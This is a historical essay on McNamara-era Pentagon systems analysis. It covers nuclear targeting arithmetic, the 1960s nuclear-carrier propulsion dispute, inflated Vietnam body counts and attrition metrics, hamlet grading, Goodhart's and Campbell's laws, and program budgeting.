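The officers who wrote the war plan asked how best to use the weapons available, rather than how many to buy. In 1960 Kent, then a colonel, helped the Air Force win approval for the Single Integrated Operational Plan, which assigned the country's nuclear weapons to targets. The Army and Navy disputed how much damage the attacks would do. Kent advised his superiors to present the plan as the best use of the weapons available, with "not a hint as to any requirement". Whether the damage was too little or too much became a separate issue, and Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates approved the plan.

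McNamara used assured destruction to set a minimum number of weapons, based on hypothetical attacks on cities, and not as a war plan. The planners in Omaha aimed the weapons they received at a much wider range of targets, so the percentages McNamara gave Congress were a poor guide to what the weapons would hit. Even in Washington, officials did not consider only cities when sizing the force, because Kent persuaded Brown and Enthoven to allow for one American warhead against each Soviet silo.

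The planners had their own criterion, a 90 per cent chance of destroying each target. Later in the 1960s, three analysts from McNamara's staff complained that this figure had no firm basis in policy or mathematics. They called it "ridiculous" to aim 200 warheads, five per site, at 40 suspected missile-defense sites around Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. Kent defended the number by asking how many of 1,000 warheads would reach other targets if the planners first used some to destroy the defenses. The answer was 520 with no warheads aimed at the sites, 696 with four per site, and 694 with five. Five was therefore about right, though Kent admitted that the planners had reached it for reasons that were not entirely compelling.

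Kent's answer depended on assuming that each Soviet interceptor worked 80 per cent of the time, the top of an intelligence estimate that ran from 20 to 80. At 20 per cent, the same arithmetic gives one warhead per site, or 40 in all. Kent thought it prudent to plan for the worst case. The planners therefore set aside as many warheads for one suspected defensive complex as Enthoven and Smith's table required, at one megaton each, for the assured destruction of the whole Soviet Union.

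## The dispute over nuclear-powered aircraft carriers

McNamara based the size of the missile force mainly on one task, but an aircraft carrier has many. It may be used to bomb targets in a long war, support troops ashore, or reach a crisis quickly to try to prevent a war. In 1963 he chose oil over nuclear power for the Navy's next carrier, CVA 67, later named the *John F. Kennedy*. In August 1965 he approved reactors for the next three carriers.

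Congress had authorized CVA 67 as an oil-burning ship. Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, reopened the question of its propulsion at the end of 1962. His engineers had designed a four-reactor plant with nearly the power of the eight reactors in the *Enterprise*, then the only nuclear carrier. The fullest account of what followed is *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), an official history friendlier to Rickover than to McNamara.

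### The price of a reactor

Duncan gives these estimates of what nuclear power would add to the cost of oil-burning ships:

| Item | Extra cost of nuclear power |
|---|---|
| CVA 67: reactor plant, including design, installation and testing | $81 million |
| CVA 67: first load of reactor fuel, enough for about seven years | $32 million |
| Escort frigate (Navy estimate, 1960) | 50% |
| Escort frigate (Defense Secretary's office, 1960) | 100% |
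| The Navy's five-year shipbuilding program (McNamara, 1963) | at least $600 million |

For CVA 67 the total was $113 million, which overstates the difference because the nuclear ship would come with seven years of fuel, while the oil-burning ship would still need oil. The oil-burning carrier *Independence* used about 5.5 million gallons during 43 days of the Cuban missile crisis. At that rate, and at an assumed ten cents a gallon, a carrier operating all year would burn about $33 million worth of oil in seven years, roughly the price of the reactor fuel. Carriers spend part of each year in port, so the saving would be smaller unless the tankers that deliver the oil are also counted.

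Supporters of nuclear ships wanted this kind of accounting. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1965), one speaker asked for "true, complete costs" over a ship's useful life, including repairs and refueling. Those costs depend on how long the ship serves. *Integrity at the Helm*, a book on a later carrier, notes that probably nobody at the time imagined the Navy would operate carriers for as long as fifty years. A longer life spreads the cost of the reactor plant over more years but also requires more refuelings.

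### Equal numbers, equal money or equal strength

McNamara never disputed that nuclear power was the better choice if the Navy would get the same number of carriers either way. In April 1963 the secretary of the Navy, Fred Korth, and the chief of naval operations, Admiral George Anderson, argued in roughly these terms when they asked for nuclear power in every new major warship above 8,000 tons. They said it was difficult to put a dollar value on the advantages.

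McNamara wanted to compare forces of equal cost, which was the fixed-budget comparison that Hitch and McKean recommended. He told Korth that cost mattered because "it is a measure of what is being given up elsewhere", whether in the Navy, the rest of the government or the economy. He added that he was not setting an arbitrary budget ceiling. It was fair to ask the Navy for this comparison, since it wanted both reactors and a full set of ships.

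In September Korth replied by citing a Navy study, still under review, which found that five task groups built around nuclear carriers would be as effective as six built around oil-burning ones. If so, a nuclear group is worth 1.2 oil-burning groups, and the reactors are good value as long as they add less than 20 per cent to the group's cost.

Whether the reactors meet a 20 per cent limit on extra cost depends on what the analyst counts. The carrier *Forrestal* cost $218 million in the 1950s, and 20 per cent of that is about $44 million, far less than the extra $113 million for CVA 67. An analyst who counts only the ship will therefore reject the reactors. If the analyst also counts the aircraft, escorts and supply ships, the reactors meet the limit if the whole group costs more than $565 million. Making the escorts nuclear too would raise the extra cost again.

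*Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968*, a Pentagon history by Poole (2013), reports that the Navy conceded in its study that the conventional force would cost slightly less, but claimed that the operational advantages of nuclear power more than made up for the difference. McNamara said he was "absolutely certain" that six oil-burning groups were superior to five nuclear ones, but he had little basis for such certainty. Duncan reports that a study McNamara cited favored nuclear forces at equal cost, and that a later investigation showed neither side could rely on it.

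The exchange of six groups for five was also rather hypothetical. A 1961 Navy treatise had said that nuclear power would not let the service reduce its number of combatant ships. In 1964 Korth's successor, Paul Nitze, still concluded that the Navy needed at least fifteen attack carriers and thought the new ones should be nuclear.

### Rickover's case and the farmer's truck

Rickover and his allies thought a ratio of five to six failed to describe what they were buying. A nuclear carrier could cross an ocean at high speed, go around a storm or a submarine patrol, and start fighting without waiting for a tanker. It was less exposed because it did not have to hold a steady course while refueling. Its reactors produced no corrosive smoke and could power new radars without shortening the ship's range. Nobody could say which of these advantages would matter in the next war, so Rickover wanted a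 ship with fewer limits.

Vice Admiral John Hayward, who had commanded the *Enterprise* task force off Cuba, wrote in January 1963 that the ship was outperforming every other carrier. He warned that weighing technology in dollars and cents now could prevent victory later. But the Cuban crisis did not test the ship's main advantage, since the carriers stayed near Cuba and could refuel regularly. McNamara pointed out that the Navy had lacked escorts and patrol craft in the crisis, and that putting reactors in more carriers would not provide them.

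Hayward's experience in the Atlantic in February is better evidence. The weather was so bad that he could not refuel his oil-burning destroyers for 48 hours, and he had to slow down to save their fuel. This shows the value of independence from tankers, but also that a nuclear carrier does not have it when its escorts burn oil.

Rickover was still arguing the point a decade later. In *Nuclear Warships and the Navy's Future*, an address to the San Diego Press Club, Rickover (1974) called the need for a worldwide fuel supply "the Achilles' heel of our oil-fired Navy." He recalled a 1948 study in which the Navy's analysts valued a nuclear submarine at 1.41 times a conventional one, for about twice the cost. By that reckoning, a dollar spent on nuclear submarines bought only about 70 per cent as much military value as a dollar spent on conventional ones.

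This is a good warning about false precision, because no nuclear submarine went to sea until 1955, but it is weaker support for nuclear carriers. Reactors let submarines run underwater at full speed without air for their engines, but the Navy admitted in its 1961 treatise that reactors would not transform surface ships in the same way.

The dispute reached Congress that autumn. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Nuclear propulsion for naval surface vessels* (1964) records hearings on 30 and 31 October and 13 November 1963. McNamara had ordered construction of the oil-burning ship on 25 October, which annoyed the chairman, Senator John Pastore. The committee was not neutral, since it oversaw reactor development and already favored a nuclear carrier.

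McNamara told the committee that the budget was not a factor, since the country could afford whatever defense it needed. He compared the Navy to a farmer whose truck moves grain at 30 miles an hour, and asked why the farmer should pay more for a truck that goes 80 if 30 is fast enough.

The truck analogy replaces the test McNamara had used in April. He had asked then what else the money would buy, but the farmer asks only whether the cheaper truck is good enough, and in the analogy it is already settled that 30 miles an hour meets the need. The analogy also leaves out the Navy's best argument. On long trips a truck that goes 80 can deliver more than twice as much grain in a day, so the farmer may need fewer trucks. He can't tell whether the faster truck is worth the price without knowing how much grain he has and how far it must go. McNamara thought the occasions when a nuclear carrier would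 do better were probably rare, but this was a judgment about future wars, and he had no way to calculate it.

Time's *Defense* reported that the committee described his arguments as "illogical," "exaggerated" and "not persuasive." The committee called the extra cost minor and recommended nuclear power for all new first-line surface ships. It left shipbuilding programs to other committees, so it did not have to choose what the Navy should give up.

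### What changed by 1965

McNamara visited Rickover's Bettis laboratory, near Pittsburgh, on 24 April 1964. He showed no interest in the four-reactor plant but became enthusiastic about a two-reactor design, which would need fewer operators and components. Rickover and his project officer, David Leighton, later guessed that the smaller number of reactors gave McNamara a way to accept nuclear carriers without reversing his decision on CVA 67.

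The cost data had not changed by then. A week after the visit, Nitze asked Rickover for the plant's cost, size and weight, but Rickover could not supply them because the design was still too rough. On 7 August McNamara asked the Atomic Energy Commission to develop the plant, though he did not yet promise to put it in a carrier.

In September, the Navy's research group, the Center for Naval Analyses, issued an interim report comparing nuclear and oil-burning carrier groups of about equal cost. Its analysts spent the money saved by not buying reactors on extra supply ships for the oil-burning group. This method counted the cost of oilers, a spillover if the analyst looks only at the carrier, against the oil-burning ship. A two-reactor carrier cost about as much as, or less than, the *Kennedy* plus a fast ammunition-oiler and a fleet oiler, depending on the method of calculation.

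With oil-burning escorts in both cases, the report found that the nuclear carrier was about 10 per cent more capable than the *Kennedy* in sustained operations. In an emergency, its group could respond at more than twice the distance without support. A year earlier the Navy had claimed a 20 per cent advantage, which is more than the first figure but far less than the second. If a planner took a weighted average of the two gains, 10 and 100 per cent, it would reach 20 per cent with a weight of only one ninth on the emergency response, since 10 + 90 × 1/9 = 20. This is only an illustration, because distance and fighting power are different things, but it shows how much could depend on what McNamara meant by "rare".

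How the saved money would be spent also mattered. In 1963 the Navy assumed it would go to a sixth task group, while the 1964 analysts assumed it would go to oilers and ammunition ships. Both are equal-cost comparisons, but neither covers everything McNamara had asked about, such as what the Army could have done with the money.

Admiral David McDonald, Anderson's successor, thought the report was still unfair to nuclear power because it assumed that the enemy would sink no supply ships. The final version, in February 1965, allowed for the supply ships' vulnerability and found further advantages for the nuclear carrier. In August Hitch sent McNamara a memorandum on the arguments for and against nuclear power and asked whether the carriers planned for 1967, 1969 and 1971 should be nuclear, and McNamara wrote "Yes" beside each.

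Poole emphasizes the new reactor and longer-lasting fuel, while Duncan gives more weight to Congress. The day before McNamara asked for the new plant, his research director, Harold Brown, met two committee members, Pastore and Melvin Price, who warned that the next carrier would be nuclear or would not be built. Rickover, Leighton and Price, who had all wanted a nuclear ship, later recalled Brown saying "Let's face it, Bob made a mistake." Brown himself had recommended nuclear power for CVA 67 in 1962.

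The timing suggests that politics and the new design persuaded McNamara first, and that the study then gave him a way to justify the decision by his stated criterion, the best military result for a given expenditure, which had not changed. But he had refused to approve a nuclear carrier until the Navy finished its study, so the analysis may have mattered to him as more than a justification.

McNamara continued to resist nuclear escorts. The interim report had found that making two of a group's four escorts nuclear added less than 20 per cent to the response range of an oil-burning carrier's group, but about 90 per cent to that of a nuclear carrier's. An analyst who judged each escort without considering the carrier it accompanied would miss this. McNamara agreed in 1966 that a nuclear carrier needed nuclear escorts to realize its potential, but thought the Navy had enough of them. The Navy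 never built many more, and in the early 1990s it had seven nuclear carriers and nine nuclear cruisers, as the frigates were now called. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Nuclear-Powered Surface Ships* cites a 2006 Navy study in which nuclear power added $600 million to $800 million to the purchase price of such a ship.

### The officers' complaint

Many officers saw the carrier dispute as an example of a wider problem. Anderson, who had just retired, complained in September 1963 that operations analysts in the Pentagon were working "at the wrong echelon", above the professional military instead of advising it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963), subtitled "Tool or Club?", opened with his remarks. It explained that the services now had to send McNamara studies of perhaps four or five alternatives with each request, and that they often received a system that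 was not their first choice.

The magazine objected that the studies favored what analysts could count, though it did not want to abolish them and said the Air Force had pioneered them. McNamara had said that strategic forces lent themselves to "reasonably precise calculation", and he preferred missiles to bombers based on the number of targets destroyed per dollar. A bomber can also search for mobile or unknown targets, but an analyst who starts with a fixed target list gives it no credit for this. The objection is serious, and it applied in a similar way to the carrier's freedom from tankers before the 1964 study.

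Some of the magazine's other examples are less damaging. Its point that wartime convoys existed to deliver cargo was much the same as Hitch's, and is a reason to choose a better criterion rather than to do less analysis. The magazine also claimed that McNamara would never have bought the expensive Polaris submarines if cost-effectiveness had been his only consideration. But submarines are hard to destroy in a first strike, and a cost-effectiveness study can account for this by counting surviving missiles.

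Its main example was the Berlin airlift, in which aircraft carried more than a million and a half tons of coal. Nobody would normally move coal by air, but the Soviet blockade had closed the cheaper routes, so cost "was not a factor." Ignoring cost is sensible when there is no alternative, but McNamara had an alternative to a nuclear carrier. An officer who ignores the carrier's cost is still applying a criterion, which is to choose the most capable ship regardless of price.

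Navy leaders had not always favored that criterion. In 1959 Admiral Arleigh Burke, then chief of naval operations, and other officers told Congress that they needed a carrier, whatever its propulsion. The civilian Secretary of the Navy said that nuclear power was not worth an extra $120 million. Another admiral testified in 1960 that an oil-burning carrier could operate its aircraft for four days without replenishment and a nuclear one for only five or six. They were comparing costs and benefits much as McNamara later did.

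The *Enterprise* entered service in 1961, and experience with the ship gave officers good reason to change their minds. But in January 1963 the vice chief of naval operations still saw no reason to change the plan for CVA 67. When Rickover asked that year whether professional officers or military analysts should decide what weapons to buy, he assumed that the officers agreed.

Their rule for ships above 8,000 tons did not set a value on the advantages either. Rickover had argued that a reactor took up too much space in a smaller ship, so the rule amounted to using reactors wherever they fitted. The Navy could use it to identify which ships could have nuclear power, but not to decide how many other ships to give up for them.

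McNamara's demand for numbers did not always reveal the underlying judgment. In 1967 Rear Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the Navy's own systems analysis office, studied how many escorts the fleet needed. He preferred a large number of simpler ships but, according to Poole, he added a supplement mainly to mollify Rickover. It found little difference in the measurable costs and benefits, so it relied on the unmeasurable ones to justify 14 to 18 more nuclear frigates. Zumwalt privately thought the assumptions were unprovable and biased in Rickover's favor.

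## Body counts and attrition in Vietnam

Officers in the carrier dispute complained that McNamara's civilians trusted numbers too much, but in Vietnam the military command supplied most of the numbers and the Systems Analysis Office wrote some of the sharpest criticism of them.

From 1965, American combat units fought to defend the government of South Vietnam against regular North Vietnamese troops and the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement whose fighters Americans called the Viet Cong. General William Westmoreland led the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, from 1964 to 1968. The U.S. government never let the Army invade Laos or North Vietnam on a large scale. As Edwin Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers*, the military therefore placed much of its hope in attrition, which meant wearing down the communist forces inside South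 Vietnam.

This implied a simple criterion. If the communists lose *L* men a week and can replace *R*, their force shrinks only when *L* is greater than *R*. Officials called the moment when *L* first exceeded *R* the crossover point. After it, a force of *S* men lasts *S*/(*L* − *R*) weeks.

This criterion was a proxy for what the United States wanted, a South Vietnamese government that could survive. Killing communist soldiers would achieve that only if the communists gave up once their losses were high enough. The political scientist John Mueller called this assumed limit a "breaking point", and he judged that the communists kept fighting despite losses that were, relative to population, almost without precedent in modern history. *L* − *R* also left out American losses, so it set no limit on how many Americans might die in the effort.

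### Counting the dead

After a fight, soldiers counted the enemy bodies they could find and their commanders reported the number up the chain. For every hundred reported dead, MACV added 28 men to its estimate of enemy losses, and by 1967 it added 35, to account for wounded men who would later die or be permanently disabled. At the 1967 rate, a hundred falsely reported deaths lowered the estimate of enemy strength by 135 men.

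The kill ratio divided enemy dead by allied dead. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, reports that it rose from 3.3 to 4.2 during 1966. The volume accepts that enemy losses were overstated but still treats the trend as meaningful because the bias was "reasonably consistent". This reasoning is fair for a trend, since if every report is 20 per cent too high, a rise from one half-year to the next is still a rise. But the crossover point depends on whether the level of losses exceeds the level of replacements, so a constant bias can make it look as if the communists have passed that point when they haven't.

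Low body counts hurt officers' chances of promotion, so they had good reason to report high ones. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that callers would ask for his body count after a battle and tell him to make one up if he didn't know it. He would eventually say something like 250 to get rid of them. Douglas Kinnard, an officer who worked on operations analysis at MACV, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. "Well, brigade commanders aren't," the general replied, according to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

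In 1974 Kinnard, by then a retired brigadier general and a professor, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Frank Jones, in *Post-War Truth Telling*, reports that 64 per cent, or about 111 men, completed it. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated" and 55 per cent called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. Even if none of the generals who did not reply thought the counts were often inflated, about 39 per cent of all 173 did.

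Kinnard questioned the generals after the American withdrawal, when some may have wanted to distance themselves from the method. He asked how often officers inflated the counts, not by how much. He later told a newspaper that 61 per cent had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording Jones gives. Still, the generals were criticizing a system they had helped to run. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one of them: "Many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief [dismissal from command]."

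The total may nevertheless have been roughly right. Moïse points out that American artillery and aircraft killed many people in places nobody inspected afterward, that communist troops often carried off their dead, and that others must have died of disease. He thinks these uncounted deaths at least approximately offset the false reports. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, published a similar argument that American estimates were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent.

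If so, two large errors happened to cancel. MACV could have had a reasonably accurate national total and still have been unable to tell which brigades or tactics were working, because the officers who fabricated the most enemy deaths looked the most effective.

### How many communists were left

To judge attrition, MACV also had to know how many enemy soldiers there were. It had reasonable evidence about regular combat units but very little about the rest. Its figure for "political" personnel, mainly Communist Party members and local administrators, was 39,175 in January 1966 and did not change until October 1967.

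In May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief wanted to roughly double the count of enemy political personnel and raise the counts of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the President would react. The CIA pressed for higher numbers that summer. Even the lowest figures analysts could defend pointed to a total well over 400,000, while the official total was about 297,000. In October MACV removed the militias and political personnel from the total, which fell by about 60,000, to 235,852, even though the guerrilla count had risen.

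The pressure also affected the count of regular troops. At the end of January 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it admitted that the true figure had been 93,501. Moïse thinks that officials might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously if MACV had acknowledged the build-up.

Body counts at least came from people who had been at the battle, but headquarters could adjust the enemy strength figures without any false report from the field by changing who counted as an enemy soldier.

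### The arithmetic of April 1967

In March 1967 Westmoreland asked for more troops. His "minimum essential" request was for about 84,000 above the approved plan, and his "optimum" request was for about 200,000. In a reply drafted in April, Enthoven's staff began by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the communists had no control over their losses. They then calculated how many men the communists would lose each week against each size of American force. MACV and the government's intelligence board agreed that the communists could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely. The gaps in the table are the differences between the calculated weekly losses and that number.

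| American force | Troops in South Vietnam | Weekly losses at the early-1967 peak | Gap | Weekly losses at the 1966 average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | 483,000 | 3,188 | −77 | 2,121 | −1,144 |
| Minimum essential | 559,000 | 3,404 | +139 | 2,265 | −1,000 |
| Optimum | 676,000 | 3,696 | +431 | 2,460 | −805 |

At the average rate, no force on the list reaches the crossover point. At the peak rate, the optimum force exceeds it by 431 men a week, or about 22,400 a year. The staff wrote that eliminating the enemy would take "over 10 years". It would take 13 years if the enemy had the official strength of 297,000, and 18 if it had the 400,000 that the CIA's evidence suggested. The minimum force would need 41 years even on the official figure.

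In the table, the optimum force had 40 per cent more Americans than the approved plan but would raise enemy losses by only 16 per cent, presumably because South Vietnamese troops and air power already caused many of the losses. If this relationship stayed linear, raising enemy losses from the 1966 average to 3,265 would take roughly 650,000 more Americans, for a total of over 1.1 million.

Inflated counts would have strengthened the argument. If MACV had overstated losses by more than 13 per cent, the true figure for the optimum force at the peak rate would also fall below 3,265. An overstatement of that size is within the range of error given in War on the Rocks.

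The staff then withdrew the concession, reasoning that the communists could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the Americans did, because they started most of the fights. Enthoven thought the draft neglected the political and psychological problems of adding troops without end. In his own outline for McNamara, he argued that enemy losses had not risen in proportion to American forces over the previous 18 months, and that another 200,000 men would not raise losses beyond what the communists could sustain or were willing to accept.

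The draft also proposed a different test, under which the United States would send only enough troops to deter a Chinese invasion and prevent military defeat and excessive terrorism. The staff thought the United States already had enough troops in Vietnam to do this.

### Who started the fights

The evidence about who started the fights came from several small studies, which *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints along with the Army's objections. In May 1967 the office published an analysis of 56 firefights from 1966, using detailed accounts by the military writers S. L. A. Marshall and F. J. West. In 37 of them the communists attacked an American position, ambushed a moving unit or fired on troops as they landed. In seven more, an American unit ran into a concealed enemy who was ready for it. The communists had therefore chosen the fight, or at least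 had the advantage of surprise, in 44 of the 56 cases (79 per cent).

Writers tend to pick dramatic battles, so the analysts also looked at commanders' reports on 77 operations. These helped little because the narratives explained only 3,600 of the 9,458 enemy casualties they listed. Of the casualties that the analysts could attribute to one side's initiative, 62 per cent came from fights the enemy had sought.

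A 1968 statistical test used monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968 to examine whether the Americans and their allies controlled the pace of the fighting. If they did, deaths on both sides should have risen and fallen with allied operations. The rate of communist attacks accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in communist deaths and 87 per cent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations accounted for almost none of the variation in either, though the number of days that allied battalions spent on operations accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in communist deaths.

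These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The period includes the Tet Offensive and the attacks of May 1968, and a few extreme months can produce a high correlation by themselves. The pattern also did not hold in one of the country's four military regions, the central highlands and nearby coast. The analysts called their findings tentative.

The Army Staff objected that the two measures of activity did not match, because an allied operation counted once whether it led to one clash or a dozen, while each enemy attack counted separately. This is a good objection, since a crude measure of allied activity would hide any effect of that activity. The Army also argued that a side which uses its initiative mainly to avoid combat is not dominating the battlefield. The office replied that this standard suited a conventional war like Korea, but that in a long guerrilla war the communists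 needed only to lose men slowly enough to outlast the Americans. That seems right about attrition, but it doesn't address the possibility that keeping the enemy in the jungle might have value in itself.

The best of the studies appeared in May 1969. It used Army historians' reports on 68 engagements from October 1966 to May 1968, and was the first to relate deaths to which side had started the fight.

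| | Communists started | Americans started |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements (of 68; neither side in 2) | 46 | 20 |
| Share of communist deaths | 77% | 23% |
| Share of American deaths | 84% | 15% |
| Communist dead per American dead | 7.8 | about 12 |

The fights the communists started caused most of the American deaths. A general who judged battles by the kill ratio would still have welcomed them, since the communists lost nearly eight men for each American. But the communists could choose not to start these fights, and the analysts calculated that the communists could have avoided 63 per cent of their losses in them by not attacking bases, ambushing units or firing on landing zones.

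The analysts acknowledged that the communists could not hide forever, because they had local networks to protect and wanted to kill Americans and disrupt the government. In 1968 the communists chose to attack on a huge scale and suffered casualties that seriously weakened them. In a January 1970 follow-up, the office concluded that the Americans had since gained moderate control over deaths on both sides, while the communists had almost lost their ability to raise American deaths. The office's 1967 finding was therefore about who could choose the level of losses, and did not mean that the communists would always choose well.

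### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System was another test used alongside attrition. From January 1967 it graded every known hamlet in South Vietnam on security and on services such as schools and health care. In A hamlets, the government had essentially eliminated the communists and was working well. B and C hamlets were under reasonably secure government control. The communists had a significant presence at night in D hamlets, dominated E hamlets at night, and clearly controlled "VC" hamlets.

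| | Graded A, B or C | Graded VC |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 40% | 33% |
| January 1968 | 45% | 32% |
| May 1968 | 40% | 35% |
| January 1969 | 60% | 25% |
| January 1970 | 81% | 5% |

These percentages, calculated from Moïse's figures, leave out hamlets that nobody had graded, of which there were more than 1,600 in January 1969.

Whether the government controls the countryside is a much better question than how many people its allies have killed. But American and Vietnamese officers could influence the grades for their own areas, and they often made things look better than they were. The count could also omit hamlets that the communists ran completely, because the government might not recognize them. Still, the grades did get worse after Tet, and Moïse thinks they were probably more realistic than the body counts or MACV's strength figures.

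The grades could also improve for reasons that had little to do with winning people over. Americans often reported the percentage of people, rather than hamlets, under government control, and this percentage rose when people fled communist areas to escape American bombing. By 1970 pacification officials preferred to bring as many hamlets as possible under superficial control before strengthening their hold on any. Four-fifths of the hamlets were then in the top three grades, but fewer than 4 per cent were graded A.

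### Who chose these measures

Evidence from the time suggests that the attrition strategy came from Saigon, though a common version of the story blames McNamara and his analysts. Small Wars Journal's *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army*, for example, calls the crossover point one of McNamara's metrics. The office began its May 1967 paper by noting that MACV's briefings and public statements emphasized killing the enemy faster than he could recruit and infiltrate replacements, and then asked whether this was practical or wise. McNamara's memoir, *In Retrospect*, also attributes the strategy to Westmoreland, though McNamara had an obvious interest in doing so and had recommended sending many of the troops who carried it out.

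McNamara is partly to blame for the appetite for numbers. When State Department analysts used his own kind of statistics in October 1963 to show that the war was going badly, he was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure it never happened again. Kinnard's obituary attributes the emphasis on body counts to McNamara's demands. But Moïse doubts that the military would have relied much less on statistics without him, and its briefings remained full of figures long after he left.

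McNamara stopped believing in attrition before his staff had finished the calculation. In October 1966 he told the President, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, that the communists must be losing more than 60,000 men a year to battle deaths and could apparently more than replace them.

The Systems Analysis Office had some say over how many troops went to Vietnam but very little over what they did there. A chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a* shows Enthoven reporting on the Army's changes to the deployment plan in 1966. His staff sent about 350 copies of their analyses each month to officials and commanders, with a notice on the first page that these were not official and did not necessarily reflect the Secretary's views. In 1967 the government granted Westmoreland far fewer troops than he had requested, and the Pentagon's historians titled their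 account "Slightly More of the Same". American strength was 536,100 at the end of 1968, well short of the 676,000 he had called optimum.

Enthoven and Smith argued in *How Much Is Enough?* that the war suffered from too little systematic analysis, not too much. Events in the spring of 1967 support their argument. Westmoreland had asked for up to 200,000 men without explaining how they would prevent defeat, and the Pentagon's historians observed that at the start of that year nobody had yet asked who was initiating the battles. *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of the book, concluded that McNamara had sometimes failed at what looked like his greatest strength, running the Pentagon by reason and research.

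Enthoven and Smith's case for more analysis faces two good objections. McNamara had reached the main conclusion by October 1966 and told the President, so a lack of analysis does not explain why the war continued. More analysis would also have required more data from the field, where officers were already inventing data. The analysts could not explain most of the enemy casualties in the commanders' own reports, and a demand for fuller reports might have produced more detailed fabrications. Enthoven and Smith were also defending their own office, though they were right that its advice had rarely determined how the Army fought.

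### Two different failures

The attrition criterion would have failed even if every officer had reported body counts honestly, because the communists had considerable control over their losses and were willing to bear far more of them than the Americans expected. Hitch would have called this a bad choice of criterion.

The inflated counts were a separate problem. They arose because MACV judged officers by numbers that the officers themselves supplied. The hamlet grades were inflated for the same reason, although they measured something closer to the objective. The British economist Charles Goodhart and the American psychologist Donald Campbell both described the general problem in the mid-1970s. Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Campbell argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions about people,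 the more those people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. He gave the Vietnam body counts as one example. Both ideas are now usually called Goodhart's law, but Campbell's version fits Vietnam better.

A measure can distort the work itself, as Campbell described, even when everyone reports truthfully. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. A Vietnamese naval officer recalled that the patrols then went where fishing boats were thickest, instead of where they were most likely to find communists. Body counts could do much more harm. One general in Kinnard's survey shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

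The phrase "McNamara fallacy" mixes the two failures. Most accounts trace it to the pollster Daniel Yankelovich, who was writing about business in the early 1970s. The financial writer George Goodman spread Yankelovich's description in *Supermoney* (1972), published under the pen name Adam Smith. In it, people first measure what is easy to measure, then ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number, then presume the rest is unimportant, and finally act as if it did not exist.

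Much of this describes a bad choice of criterion, and none of it depends on anyone cheating. MACV's figure of 39,175 political personnel is an almost perfect example of an arbitrary number. McNamara is a less obvious example by 1966, when he told Johnson that pacification had "if anything gone backward" and that South Vietnam's political progress had not reached the provinces. The next spring, his analysts wrote that America's only hope was a South Vietnamese nationalism as strong and patient as Hanoi's, which they did not try to quantify.

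## Program budgeting in the Pentagon and beyond

The Systems Analysis Office could do little about how the Army fought in Vietnam because the office's influence came through the budget. The 1961 budgeting system, PPBS, gave the office a regular role in deciding which forces the country would pay for. Lyndon Johnson was so impressed with the system that in 1965 he ordered the main civilian agencies to adopt it too.

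### How the system worked

The old Pentagon budget listed what each service spent on categories such as personnel, procurement, construction and research. To find out what the country was spending on nuclear retaliation, an official had to search the accounts of both the Air Force and the Navy. Hitch's staff regrouped the same spending into nine major programs, including strategic retaliatory forces, continental air and missile defense, general-purpose forces, and airlift and sealift. Each program contained elements such as the B-52 force, whose cost included crews and bases as well as aircraft. The grouping was only partly by purpose, since research and the reserves had their own programs.

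By the mid-1960s the yearly cycle ran roughly like this:

1. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary which forces they thought the country needed.
2. Enthoven's staff wrote draft memoranda from McNamara to the President, each covering one group of forces. They compared the options by cost and effect and proposed a decision. The services and the Joint Chiefs commented, and McNamara revised the drafts. His December 1964 memorandum on assured destruction came out of this process.
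3. The comptroller's staff entered McNamara's decisions in a five-year plan, which projected costs for five years and the size of the forces for eight. A service that wanted to change an approved program had to submit a formal proposal.
4. The services turned the next year of the plan into a detailed budget request. Officials then converted the programs back into the old accounts, because Congress still voted money that way.

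The plan made it harder for a service to start an expensive weapon program with a small first-year request. If an aircraft needs $20 million for research this year and $2 billion for production later, a one-year budget shows only the $20 million.

### Where to put the B-52

The Pentagon listed the B-52 under strategic forces, where it competed for money with Minuteman and Polaris missiles. In June 1965, however, B-52s began dropping conventional bombs on South Vietnam. This was work for general-purpose forces, where the B-52's natural rivals were fighter-bombers.

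A hypothetical example shows how much a program's budget heading can matter. Suppose a wing of bombers costs $100 million a year and could destroy seven targets in a nuclear war, while missiles of equal cost could destroy ten. In a conventional war, the wing could drop 12,000 tons of bombs a month, while fighter-bombers of equal cost could drop 10,000. The wing would lose to the missiles if it were listed under strategic forces but beat the fighter-bombers if it were listed under general-purpose forces, so the official who picks its heading has largely decided whether the Air Force keeps it.

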